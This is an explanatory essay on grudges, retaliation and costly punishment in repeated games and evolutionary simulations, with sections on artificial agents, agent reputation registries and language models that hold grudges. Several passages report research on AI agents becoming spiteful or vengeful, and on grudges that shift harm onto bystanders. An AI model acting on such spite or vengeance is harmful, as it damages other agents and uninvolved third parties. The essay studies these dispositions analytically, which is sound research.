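# Grudges and learned retaliation in artificial agents: does punishing defectors make cooperation safer?

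## Grudges, retaliation and punishment: the basic concepts

Retaliation means harming an agent, or ceasing to help it, because of what it did earlier. People and a few other animals retaliate, and so do artificial agents, from short programs that compete in game theory tournaments to language models that bargain with one another. Cheating an agent known to retaliate is risky, which gives others a reason to cooperate with it. But each act of retaliation does damage, and the damage can continue long after the original offence has stopped mattering. Researchers who study whether punishing defectors makes cooperation safer mostly use two small games and variations on them.

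### The prisoner's dilemma, played by hand

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating helps the other player but lowers one's own payoff, while defecting takes advantage of the other player. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two arrested robbers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. With the usual payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but if both defect for this reason, they get 1 each instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating.

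In a repeated game the same players meet many times and can respond to what happened before. Researchers usually leave the length open: after each round there is some chance, the continuation probability, that another round follows. The higher it is, the more the future matters. (If both players knew which round was the last, each would have a reason to defect in it, hence also in the round before, and so on back to the start.)

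Against a partner who always cooperates, a cheat who defects every time collects 5 a round, or 25 over the first five rounds of such a game, and the partner gets nothing.

Tit for tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Against a partner who plays it, the cheat takes 5 in round one. Both players defect from round two on and get 1 each, so after five rounds the cheat has 9 and the partner has 4.

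A Grudger cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects forever. Game theorists usually call this strategy grim trigger. The name Grudger comes from a passage in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* about birds that pick parasites off one another, which the web essay *co-operation and being nice* reprints. Dawkins's grudger grooms any stranger, but never again grooms a bird that failed to return the favour. Against the constant cheat, the totals are 9 and 4, the same as with tit for tat, because tit for tat resumes cooperating only after the other player cooperates, and the constant cheat never does.

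Tit for tat and Grudger differ in how they treat a player who defects in round one and cooperates from then on. Tit for tat defects once, in round two, and then both players return to a payoff of 3 a round. Grudger keeps defecting even though its partner now cooperates.

| Partner | Constant cheat: cheat's total, partner's total | One-time cheat: cheat's total, partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 25, 0 | 17, 12 |
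| Tit for tat | 9, 4 | 14, 14 |
| Grudger | 9, 4 | 5, 20 |

A player who cooperates for five rounds with the unconditional cooperator, tit for tat or the Grudger earns 15 points. A constant cheat earns 25 against the unconditional cooperator but only 9 against either retaliator, which is less than it would have earned by cooperating. Neither retaliator outscores the cheat. Compared with cooperating throughout, a single defection earns a player 2 points more against the unconditional cooperator, 1 point less against tit for tat, and 10 points less against the Grudger.

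However, the Grudger scores 20 only if its partner keeps cooperating while getting nothing back. If the one-time cheat gives up and goes back to defecting after round two, both players finish on 8, and neither can earn the 3 points for mutual cooperation in any later round.

### Groups, and the price of punishing

In a larger group, refusing to cooperate is a poor way to punish an offender because it hurts everyone else too. Economists study this with the public goods game, to which they can add a separate punishment stage. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, used a standard version. Each of four players received 20 money units and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the players, whatever each had paid in. A player who contributes one unit therefore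 gets only 0.4 of a unit back from it.

If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 units. If one keeps the 20 units while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the contributors with 24 each.

Players could then spend up to 10 units to reduce the earnings of any other player, who lost three units for each one spent. Suppose each of the three contributors spends 2. The free rider loses 18 and finishes with 26, less than the 32 that contributing would have brought. The contributors finish with 22. The group's total falls from 116 units to 92, and every member has less than if the contributors had not punished. The spending pays off only if the free rider, or somebody else who learns of the punishment, contributes more in later rounds.

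### Withholding, punishing, bearing a grudge, and spite

Writers on this subject often run together several things that an injured agent might do or want.

*Withholding cooperation* requires the least sacrifice of any punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punisher gives up nothing in the round itself, because a player who expects a defection gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The punisher may lose out later, since the two players might otherwise have resumed cooperating.

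Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners don’t punish*, define *costly punishment* as "paying a cost for another individual to incur a cost". Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, note that some authors also count withheld benefits as punishment. They prefer the narrower usage, which excludes withheld benefits, because it is easy to see why evolution would favour an animal that stops helping cheats, but much harder to see why it would favour one that accepts a loss to hurt them.

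Costly punishment does not, by definition, have to target a free rider. *Antisocial punishment* targets agents who contributed at least as much as the punisher, and *counter-punishment* targets agents because they punished someone. The target's identity can matter too. In *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*, Molenmaker, Gross and colleagues (2023) put students of two academic subjects into the same groups and found that they punished students from the other subject slightly more often than students from their own, whether or not the target had contributed.

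A *grudge* is a record of a past wrong that continues to change how an agent treats the wrongdoer after the next move. By this definition, a tit for tat player retaliates but bears no grudge, since it cooperates again as soon as the other player does, while a Grudger bears one permanently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intermediate strategy, gradual tit for tat, which answers each new offence with a longer run of defections and then cooperates twice as a peace offering. An agent can act on a grudge by withholding cooperation or by costly punishment.

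In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent *spiteful* if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". Their examples include vengefulness, which is valuing harm to wrongdoers for its own sake, and they distinguish this from punishing wrongdoers for instrumental reasons. An agent may withhold cooperation or use costly punishment to get better treatment later, but a spiteful agent wants the other to lose whether or not this deters anything.

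Biologists and psychologists also use the word "spite" for behaviour alone. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* applies it to actions that leave both parties worse off. An agent can meet one definition of spite without meeting the other.

The same act of punishment can fit several motives. In the experiment by Pfattheicher and Keller, players knew they would never meet the same person twice, yet three quarters of them paid at least once to punish someone who had contributed less than they had. They could hardly have been protecting their own future dealings with that person. They may have wanted revenge, or they may have wanted to help whoever met the free rider next. Raihani and Bshary add a competitive motive. If the target loses 3 for every 1 the punisher spends, a punisher who spends 2 makes the target lose 6 and so gains 4 relative to the target,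 even if the target never behaves any better.

A grudge that looks irrational in the short run can also be an advantage in the long run. In the 2013 conference paper *Grateful Agents and Agents that Hold a Grudge*, Pimentel describes a friend, David, who played a board game of military strategy and, once attacked, kept attacking the same opponent until the end. David usually lost those games, but the other players learned to pick different targets, and over many evenings the habit gave David an advantage. A grudge deters only opponents who recognise it, and Pimentel proposed giving artificial agents both the disposition to hold grudges and the ability to recognise that disposition in others.

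### How a grudge outlives its first holder

Artificial agents are often replaced, copied and restarted, so it matters whether a grudge ends with the agent that formed it. A grudge can outlast that agent in three ways, each of which passes on something different.

Successors may inherit the *disposition* to retaliate. A bird that hatches with Dawkins's grudger gene has no grudges yet, but it will form one as soon as another bird cheats it. In AI, the equivalent is copying a model's weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training and that determine how it responds to its inputs. If training has made a model quick to retaliate, every copy will be equally quick to retaliate, even without a record of the original's conflicts.

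Successors or allies may instead inherit the *memory* of the wrong. A language model's memory is held as text, in a stored file of notes or the transcript of earlier rounds. Experimenters control how much of it the model sees by setting the history length, the number of past rounds visible when the model chooses its next move. *The Memory Curse* (2026) paired "forgivers", models that saw 2 past rounds, with "grudge-holders", models that saw 80. In a trust game, the grudge-holders cooperated significantly less than their partners, and the paper attributes the effect more to what the history contained than to its length. If that is right, a fresh model that reads the same file should inherit the grudge even though no one has cheated it.

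On the remaining route, the wrongdoer's offspring inherit its *bad name*. An inherited reputation is a standing, good or bad, that an agent has from birth because of its parent's conduct. Albert and Rusch (2024), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Golden Opportunities for Defection, and Inclusive Reputation*, model a population in which a successful exploiter's child has a bad reputation before it has done anything. Other agents are therefore forewarned when they meet the child, which protects cooperation in the model.

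AI developers are now building the shared records that this would require. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, then post a rating to a common log. A larger scheme, the proposed standard ERC-8004, has run registries of agents and of feedback about them on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

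A shared record lets strangers learn of an agent's bad reputation, but that reputation passes to the agent's offspring only if something links the old identity to the new one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests identifiers that could link the activities of sub-agents to the agent that created them. Without such a link, an agent with a bad record can drop its identity and register another, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that when this is easy enough, reputation alone may fail to discipline any agent.

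The records can also be wrong. The version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) with data up to 1 September 2026 counts 505,567 calls to post feedback in the ERC-8004 reputation registry. Yet *AgentValve* cites measurements on three blockchains in which more than 98% of feedback records contained neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. An agent that consults such a registry may shun another for a wrong that never happened.

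How to end a grudge depends on where it is stored. Deleting a memory file does not change a vengeful disposition in the model's weights, and retraining the model does not remove an entry from a public registry.

### What "more stable" and "more dangerous" mean

Cooperation is more stable when agents cooperate more often and when they resume cooperating after a mistake. Retaliation is more dangerous when carrying it out causes larger losses and when more of the harm falls on outsiders. A strategy can do well on one of these four measures and badly on another.

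How often agents cooperate is the easiest measure to count but also the easiest to misread, because different strategies can produce the same rate. If no player defects by mistake, two Grudgers cooperate in every round, and so do two tit for tat players.

Recovery matters only when there is *noise*, meaning accidental defections or misreadings of what the other player did. If one of two tit for tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection, and the first then copies that. They alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 a round each, until another accident changes the pattern. Two Grudgers do worse, because after the accidental defection and the reply to it, both defect permanently and get 1 a round each.

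As long as the threat works, nobody sees how large the losses would be if it were carried out. Macé and colleagues point out that if agents settle into cooperation backed by grim trigger, nobody carries out the threat, so training never selects against its harshness. Agents with a perfect record of cooperation can therefore still end up with a very bad outcome if one of them defects by mistake.

Pimentel uses an example with three agents in a circle to show that a grudge can push harm onto a bystander. Each round, each agent seizes land from one of the others, gaining 3 from the neighbour on its left or 2 from the one on its right, and the victim loses 2. If everyone attacks to the left, everyone nets 1. Then one agent starts holding grudges, and its usual attacker learns to attack the third agent instead. The grudge-holder now nets 3, the attacker nets 0, and the third agent drops to −1,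 although it never attacked the grudge-holder. Pimentel chose these moves by hand, so the example doesn't show how often this would happen.

The threat of retaliation can harm outsiders even when nobody retaliates. Raihani and Bshary note that, in theory, punishment can stabilise any behaviour within a group, good or bad. For example, sellers may keep their prices high because each expects a price war if it offers a discount. These sellers are cooperating in the game's sense, but their customers pay more as a result.

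## Game theory and strategy tournaments: when retaliation sustains cooperation

### How much future a grudge needs

Whether defecting against a Grudger raises a player's total score depends on how long the game is likely to last. Here *w* is the probability that the game continues after each round, and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

A player who cooperates with the Grudger throughout gets 3 now, 3 in the next round if there is one (probability *w*), 3 in the round after that (probability *w*²), and so on. The expected total is 3/(1 − *w*). A player who defects now gets 5, but the Grudger then defects in every later round, and the best reply to that is to defect too, for 1 a round. The expected total is 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good if

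3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* ≥ 1/2. This threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), the defector's gain from defecting once divided by the drop in its payoff when mutual defection begins. Defecting later doesn't help, because the expected remainder of the game is the same from every round.

A game with *w* = 1/2 lasts two rounds on average, so a permanent grudge can deter cheating even when the players expect, on average, only one more meeting. Axelrod (2000) calls the influence of later rounds the "shadow of the future".

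Tit for tat needs a longer expected game than the Grudger does to deter cheating. A cheat can take 5, accept a single 0 while tit for tat retaliates, and then go back to 3 a round. If *w* is the chance of another round, the cheat expects 5 over those two rounds and an honest player expects 3 + 3*w*, so tit for tat deters the cheat only if *w* ≥ 2/3. When *w* is between 1/2 and 2/3, only the Grudger's threat works. This is the best argument for harshness, but it assumes that nobody defects by accident.

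### What else retaliation can hold in place

The same threat can support much more than mutual cooperation. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) states the folk theorem. If two players can together reach a pair of average payoffs that gives each more than it can secure alone, some Nash equilibrium produces those payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure a payoff of 1 per round by always defecting, so the theorem covers every reachable pair of average payoffs in which both exceed 1.

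Many of these arrangements are unpleasant. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds A defects and B cooperates. A averages 4 a round and B averages 1.5. If either player deviates from this schedule, the other defects forever. B would then get only 1 a round after deviating, so it does better to comply if *w* is at least about 0.84. The threat of retaliation sustains exploitation here in the same way that it sustained cooperation above.

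Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, argued that punishment can sustain any rule in a group, whether or not it promotes cooperation. This works if members punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish rule-breakers, and if being punished is worse for a member than obeying the rule and punishing others. Each member then does best to obey and punish.

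Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that someone who punishes defectors provides a public good, and cooperators who leave the punishing to others get the benefit without the sacrifice. Too few people therefore tend to punish when only defectors are punished. Punishing non-punishers as well can keep punishment going, but it can sustain a bad rule just as well as a good one.

### When players make mistakes

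Now suppose each player accidentally makes the wrong move in 1% of rounds. The chance that neither slips in a given round is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so about one round in 50 contains a slip. Two Grudgers therefore cooperate for about 50 rounds on average before permanent conflict begins. Fewer than 2% of such pairs would cooperate for 200 rounds without a slip. Halving the error rate would only raise the average to about 100 rounds.

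Two tit for tat players do better, though perhaps not by as much as one would hope. They are always either both cooperating, both defecting, or taking turns defecting as each copies the other's last move. A slip while both cooperate or both defect starts an alternation. A slip during an alternation ends it, and is equally likely to leave them both cooperating or both defecting. In the long run, the pair spends half its time alternating, for an average of 2.5 points each per round, a quarter cooperating for 3 and a quarter defecting for 1. The overall average is 2.25 points a round instead of 3, which matches Boerlijst and colleagues' formula.

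Making errors rarer doesn't raise this figure in a very long game, because slips are also the only thing that ends a feud between two tit for tat players. (In a short game, rare errors do help, since the pair starts out cooperating and may finish before anyone slips.)

### Repairing a mistake, and what the repair costs

*Generous tit for tat* always returns cooperation but forgives some defections, one in three at these payoffs. A player who defects once in a very long game and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points immediately, getting 5 instead of 3. The generous player retaliates with probability 2/3, and the defector then loses 3 points, so the expected loss is also 2. If the generous player forgave more often, occasional defection would raise the other player's score. After an accidental defection between two generous players, about two further defections follow on average before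 one of them forgives.

But forgiveness also rewards a player that always cheats. The cheat gets 5 points in the third of rounds when the generous player forgives and 1 in the rest, for an average of 2.33 per round, compared with 1 against ordinary tit for tat.

*Contrite tit for tat*, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed, avoids this problem by keeping track of who is in the wrong. Each player is in good or bad standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing can defect against one in bad standing without losing its own. If one of two contrite players defects by mistake, it cooperates in the next round while the other retaliates, and then both cooperate again. Against a player that always defects, contrite tit for tat retaliates just as ordinary tit for tat does.

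But this works only if the players agree about what happened. If one mistakenly believes that the other defected, it retaliates, believing this is justified. The other sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn, so the two end up alternating defections, as ordinary tit for tat players do.

*Win-stay, lose-shift*, also called Pavlov, cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. If two players use it and one defects by mistake, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, and both return to cooperating. This also works when a player misreads a move, because neither has to remember who was to blame. Against a player who always defects, however, the strategy cooperates every other round. The defector alternately earns 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. Boerlijst and colleagues show that win-stay, lose-shift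 can resist invaders only if 5 + *w* is less than 3 + 3*w*, where *w* is the probability of another round. No probability satisfies this condition, but if the payoff for lone defection were 3.5 instead of 5, any *w* above 1/4 would.

| Strategy | Two copies, after one accidental defection | Two copies, average with rare slips | Constant cheat's average against it | Its own average against the cheat |
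|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grudger | Defect forever | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | Alternate until another slip | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat | About two more defections | About 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Contrite tit for tat | One retaliation | About 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | About 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

*Averages are points per round in a very long game.*

Contrite tit for tat looks like the obvious choice from this table, and it did very well when Boerlijst and colleagues simulated evolving populations. They set the payoff for lone defection at 5.5 and ran the simulation 100 times, starting each run with constant defectors. Contrite tit for tat or a close variant took over in 79 runs, and Remorse, a related error-correcting strategy, or a close variant took over in the other 21. Populations of Grudgers did not last. In theory, no lone mutant can do better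 than a Grudger in such a population, but the simulated mutants arrived in small clusters and could gain by cooperating with one another. The runs included slips but no misreadings, which contrition can't repair.

Grudgers could also learn to accept apologies. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, model a "guilt-prone" Grudger that apologises after an accidental defection and forgives others who do the same. A constant defector can apologise too, but attaching a payoff penalty to each apology helps. An honest player gets a long stretch of cooperation from one apology, while a faker has to apologise again after every defection. In their model, guilty apology evolves more easily when the players interact for a long time, when the penalty is small or moderate, and when guilt is hard to fake. But if there is any penalty at all, ordinary Grudgers can resist invasion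 by guilt-prone ones, because a lone apologiser among them takes the penalty and no one accepts its apologies.

### The Grudger in Axelrod's tournaments

These calculations pit one known strategy against another. The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to know which strategies would do well against a mixed field, and around 1980 he ran two tournaments between computer programs. The first had 14 invited entries and a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Tit for tat won with an average of 504 points a match. The Grudger, which the economist James Friedman had entered, came seventh with 473.

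Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the full table of scores, which shows where the Grudger lost those 31 points. Against the eight "nice" programs, those that were never first to defect, it scored exactly the same as tit for tat. Against the random program it scored 598 points to tit for tat's 441, since there is nothing to gain by cooperating with a partner that doesn't respond. It did much worse than tit for tat against two programs that sometimes defected first, scoring 207 with Downing and 307 with Graaskamp. Tit for tat scored 597 with each of them, so almost every round of those matches must have been cooperative.

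Rapoport and colleagues warn against reading too much into the ranking. They used the scores from the first tournament to calculate the results of a hypothetical two-stage contest, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit for tat won 11% of the time, the Grudger 4.9%, and an entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi 30%. If head-to-head victories had counted instead of points, tit for tat would have come last, because it can never outscore the player it is facing.

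*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a second tournament, whose 62 entrants designed their programs knowing the results of the first. Tit for tat won again. The Grudger finished 52nd out of 63, counting the random program. The announced chance of the game ending after each move was 0.346%, so *w* was above 0.996, far above the threshold of 1/2, and the threat of permanent retaliation could have deterred defection. But the Grudger's opponents were fixed programs, and a program that defects once to see what happens does not work out beforehand that the Grudger never forgives.

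### Larger and noisier tournaments

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980s code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in 63% of the repeats. They then added accidental moves and, separately, enlarged the field to 272 strategies. Friedman's program appears in their results only under its code name, K34R, which Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* identifies as the Grudger.

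| Tournament | Programs | Tit for tat's rank | Grudger's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's first | 15 | 1 | 7 |
| Axelrod's second | 63 | 1 | 52 |
| Second, rerun with 1% noise | 63 | 28 | 40 |
| Enlarged, no noise | 272 | 57 | 83 |
| Enlarged, 1% noise | 272 | 70 | 111 |
| Enlarged, 5% noise | 272 | 69 | 119 |

Tit for tat's fall from 1st to 28th fits the echo calculation. The Grudger's rise from 52nd to 40th is more surprising. Noise cut the field's average cooperation rate from 75% to 65%, and Knight and colleagues found that programs which cooperated less than their partners tended to do better with noise. Accidents still break the Grudger's partnerships, but this puts it at less of a disadvantage when everyone else's are breaking down too. In the enlarged field, noise lowered the Grudger's rank. Knight and colleagues add that the noisy rerun is a little unfair to the original entrants,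 who might have built in some forgiveness if the rules had mentioned errors.

Programs that retaliated firmly could also do very well in the enlarged tournament, provided they had some way of stopping. Two versions of gradual tit for tat, which makes a peace offering after it retaliates, came 9th and 14th without noise. The best of Axelrod's original entries, Otto Borufsen's, came 16th. It was a modified tit for tat with extra rules for getting out of mutual defection and alternating defections.

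Most of the top-ranked strategies had been trained automatically. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes how evolutionary and related algorithms tuned such strategies against more than 170 opponents. The trained strategies don't follow Axelrod's advice very closely. In the 2025 tournament, they cooperated with one another but seem to have exploited weaker programs.

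The plain Grudger does well in one kind of contest, invading a small population. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, put a single player of one strategy into a small population of another. Higher-scoring players were more likely to reproduce, each newcomer replaced a random member, and the process ran until only one strategy was left. Of 164 strategies, the Grudger was the second-best invader in populations of three, taking over with an average probability of 0.43, compared with 0.33 by chance. It ranked seventh in populations of seven. A permanent grudge helps in such small groups because it holds down a rival's score, which is nearly as useful there as raising one's own.

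Fool Me Once, a similar strategy that forgives one defection but never a second, overtook the Grudger in populations of seven. A strategy the researchers trained for these contests with 1% noise behaved similarly, tolerating a few defections and then defecting for the rest of the match. Offspring in these simulations, including new Grudgers, started with no history, unlike agents that inherit a reputation.

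### What a longer memory adds

Most of these strategies either react to the last move or two or never forget. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) calculated how strongly a player that remembers the last *n* rounds must react to make full cooperation the other player's best policy. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player pays a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. If a player only counts defections, each defection in memory must lower its probability of cooperating by at least *c*/(*nb*).

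If *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and players remember the last ten rounds, a single defection saves the defector 1 point but lowers the other player's chance of cooperating by 1/30 in each of the next ten rounds. The defector loses an average of 3 × 1/30 = 0.1 points per round, or 1 point in total, which exactly cancels the gain. With a memory of one round, the chance of cooperation would have to drop by 1/3 in the next round to have the same effect. A longer memory therefore allows a milder grudge, spread over more rounds, to deter defection equally well.

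Glynatsi and colleagues also simulated the evolution of players that remembered one, two or three rounds. Longer memory increased cooperation when players could react to the order of past moves, but made hardly any difference when they could only count them.

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion about counting. In their public goods games, longer memory increased the share of cooperative strategies that could resist every invader, as long as the groups were small, and selection tended to lengthen memory. Their players kept count of their own past contributions as well as those of others, which may partly explain the difference. In both papers, selection also shaped how the players used what they remembered, which doesn't happen when an experimenter simply shows a language model more rounds of history.

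### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A threat deters only if the other player believes it. After a defection, the injured player may have good reason not to carry out the threat, since retaliating can't undo the loss and may add another.

A Grudger's threat is believable in the narrow sense that once both players are defecting in every round, neither can gain by cooperating alone, which would earn 0 instead of 1. But both would gain by agreeing to cooperate again. If they can talk, they have strong reason to make that agreement, and a player who expects it has much less to fear from cheating.

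Tit for tat has a different difficulty, because retaliating can leave the victim of a defection worse off. Suppose both players use it and one has just defected. If the victim retaliates, the players begin to take turns defecting, and the victim's payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *w*²), where *w* is the probability of another round. If the victim lets the defection pass, both cooperate and the victim expects 3/(1 − *w*), which is more whenever *w* is above 2/3. But 2/3 is also the lowest value of *w* at which tit for tat deters defection. So whenever the threat is strong enough to work, the victim does better not to carry it out, except at exactly 2/3, where the two totals are equal. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude for this reason that tit for tat is never evolutionarily stable, while grim trigger is.

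One solution is for the agent to commit beforehand, so that it can't back down, for instance by letting others read the program that will choose its moves. Such commitments could matter a great deal between powerful AI systems. The alternative is a known tendency to retaliate, as Pimentel's grudge-holding agents illustrate. Pimentel proposes them for settings where agents can't inspect one another's programs or call on a mediator.

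In the simpler of the two examples, each agent either builds, gaining 1, or conquers, gaining 2 while the other loses 2. Both build for three rounds. In round four one agent conquers, and the other then attacks it in every round until the tenth. The offender learns from this retaliation, and in the next set of ten rounds both agents build throughout.

The grudge-holder's payoffs in the first set add up to 10 points, the same as it would have earned in ten peaceful rounds, so its grudge did not lower its score. This is because Pimentel has the offender keep building in four of the six rounds in which it is under attack. If the offender had fought back every time, the grudge-holder would have finished with 2 points.

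The example with three agents in a circle shows more clearly what an agent loses by starting to hold grudges. To punish its attacker, the grudge-holder must give up a better target, losing 1 point a round for nine rounds. It ends the first set with 7 points, instead of the 10 it would have earned under the usual pattern of attacks. Once the attacker has moved on to the third agent, the grudge-holder earns 30 points in every set, so it recovers the loss almost at once.

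Pimentel ran no experiment, and the offender learns the right lesson because Pimentel wrote out its moves by hand. Only one agent in each example is quick to anger, so the examples don't show what would happen if two such agents met and one misread the other. They show that a reputation for anger could be worth having, but not that artificial agents would acquire one or that others would recognise it.

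### What the theory assumes

All of these results take the payoffs as known, and the grim trigger threshold is sensitive to them. If mutual defection gives one player 2.5 a round instead of 1, because that player is strong enough to be hurt little by it, the threshold for deterring that player rises from 1/2 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8. If the player gets 3 or more, no continuation probability is high enough. Retaliation works best between players who can hurt each other about equally, and the standard game assumes they can.

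The players must also recognise each other from one round to the next and agree on how likely the game is to continue. If the true continuation probability is 0.9 but one player believes it is 0.4, that player will cheat a Grudger, and both will lose the benefits of cooperation in every round that follows.

Errors in these models are rare and independent, and no agent defects on purpose and passes it off as a mistake, except in the work on apology, where fakers are the main problem. Equilibrium calculations can show that an arrangement would last once in place, but not which of the many possible arrangements a group of agents would reach. Tournaments come closer to showing this, but their results depend on which strategies enter. Tit for tat, for example, fell from 1st to 57th in a larger field.

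The payoff table covers only the players, so a feud that wrecks something a third party depends on gets the same score as one that harms nobody else.

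## Evolutionary simulations in which grudges and reputations are passed on

When the Grudger invaded small simulated populations, each new Grudger started with no history. In other models, a bad reputation or a tendency to take revenge can outlive the agent that first had it. Agents in these models earn payoffs or gather food, have offspring and die, while researchers track which behaviours spread and whether the population survives.

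### How rare cheating unravels cooperation

In the model by Albert and Rusch, the members of a generation play a fixed number of prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different, randomly chosen partner, so no victim can retaliate in person. Everyone has a public reputation, good or bad. *Conditional cooperators* with a good reputation cooperate with partners who also have one and defect against the rest. Anyone who defects against a partner with a good reputation gets a bad one for life, so the population as a whole behaves rather like a single Grudger. After the last game, a new generation replaces the old one. Each new member has one parent, chosen with a probability proportional to the parent's total payoff, and nearly always plays that parent's strategy.

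This arrangement keeps out agents that always defect, if agents live long enough for a bad reputation to hurt them. It is much weaker against *opportunists*, which behave like conditional cooperators until they meet a "golden opportunity", a game in which defecting raises their lifetime payoff even though everyone else would punish them. An agent's last game is always such an opportunity, so if agents can count their games, cooperation unravels from the end, as in a repeated game with a known last round.

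Real agents may not know which game is their last, so Albert and Rusch also tried opportunities that arise at random. In one version, each agent plays two games. A lone defector gets 15, mutual cooperators 12 each, mutual defectors 6 each and an exploited cooperator 1. In about a third of games, chosen at random, all the payoffs are four times as high.

Suppose almost everyone is a conditional cooperator. Counting the high-stakes games, an agent that always defects earns about 6 points more than its neighbours in its first game but about 12 fewer in its second, so it has fewer children than they do. An opportunist defects only when the stakes are high. Defecting in its second game gains it 12 points, and no later partner can punish it. If it defects in its first game, it gains the same 12 points but loses almost exactly as many afterwards. On average, an opportunist earns about 2.7 points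 more than a conditional cooperator, which earns about 48 over its two games.

As opportunists spread, a good reputation loses its value. About a third of agents now reach their second game in bad standing, and a third of second games have high stakes, where opportunists defect anyway. A full-time defector that cheats in a low-stakes first game still gains 3 points, but it now loses only about 2.7 points in the second game because of its bad reputation. Full-time defectors can therefore displace the opportunists, although they could not have displaced the conditional cooperators that the opportunists replaced.

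Albert and Rusch ran 100 simulations that started with 4,000 conditional cooperators and 1,000 full-time defectors, and the cooperators survived. When they added 1,000 opportunists, the opportunists drove out the conditional cooperators and then lost to the full-time defectors.

Albert and Rusch prove that the same collapse can occur without unusually high payoffs if opportunists treat some rare event as an excuse to start defecting. If the excuse comes up in a third of games, their proof applies when the gain from exploiting a cooperator is between 60% and 100% of the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The gain must also be smaller than what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't meet this second condition, since the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. The conditions are sufficient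 but not necessary, so cooperation may still collapse when they aren't met.

Longer lives did not prevent the collapse either. In a version with ten games, a random factor scaled the payoffs of each game, and each opportunist defected when the payoffs passed its own threshold. The first opportunists defected only if payoffs were at least seven times the minimum, which happens in about one game in 49. Thresholds changed slightly at each birth. Agents with lower thresholds than their neighbours defected before they did, so thresholds kept falling until almost everyone defected in almost every game.

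### Letting children inherit the bad name

Albert and Rusch then changed one rule, so that a child starts with its parent's reputation instead of a good one. In the two-game simulation, with all other settings the same, conditional cooperators now held out against both opportunists and full-time defectors. In the ten-game simulation, conditional cooperators took over quickly.

When each agent plays only one game, a reputation that isn't passed on has no effect, because its owner never plays again. With the usual payoffs, a defector among conditional cooperators gets 5 instead of 3 and has 5/3 as many children as its neighbours. But if its children inherit its bad standing, their partners defect against them, so they get 1 instead of 3 and have a third as many children as everyone else. The defector then has only 5/9 as many grandchildren as a cooperator, and 5/27 as many great-grandchildren.

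Inherited reputations can sustain cooperation only if agents know who another agent's parent was and errors are rare. A single opportunity to cheat must also not be so profitable that one cheat's descendants become numerous enough to thrive by defecting against one another. But some errors are necessary. If nobody ever had a bad reputation, agents who cooperate with everyone would do as well as conditional cooperators and could replace them by chance, leaving the population open to defectors.

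The rule works because children almost always behave as their parents did. When a child behaves differently, its inherited reputation is misleading. Suppose a mutation makes an opportunist's child a conditional cooperator. The child inherits a bad reputation, so its partners defect against it, and under the unforgiving rule that Albert and Rusch use, it can't earn a good reputation by cooperating. Only a reporting error in its favour can clear it. The same is true of a child whose parent defected by accident or got a bad reputation through a false report.

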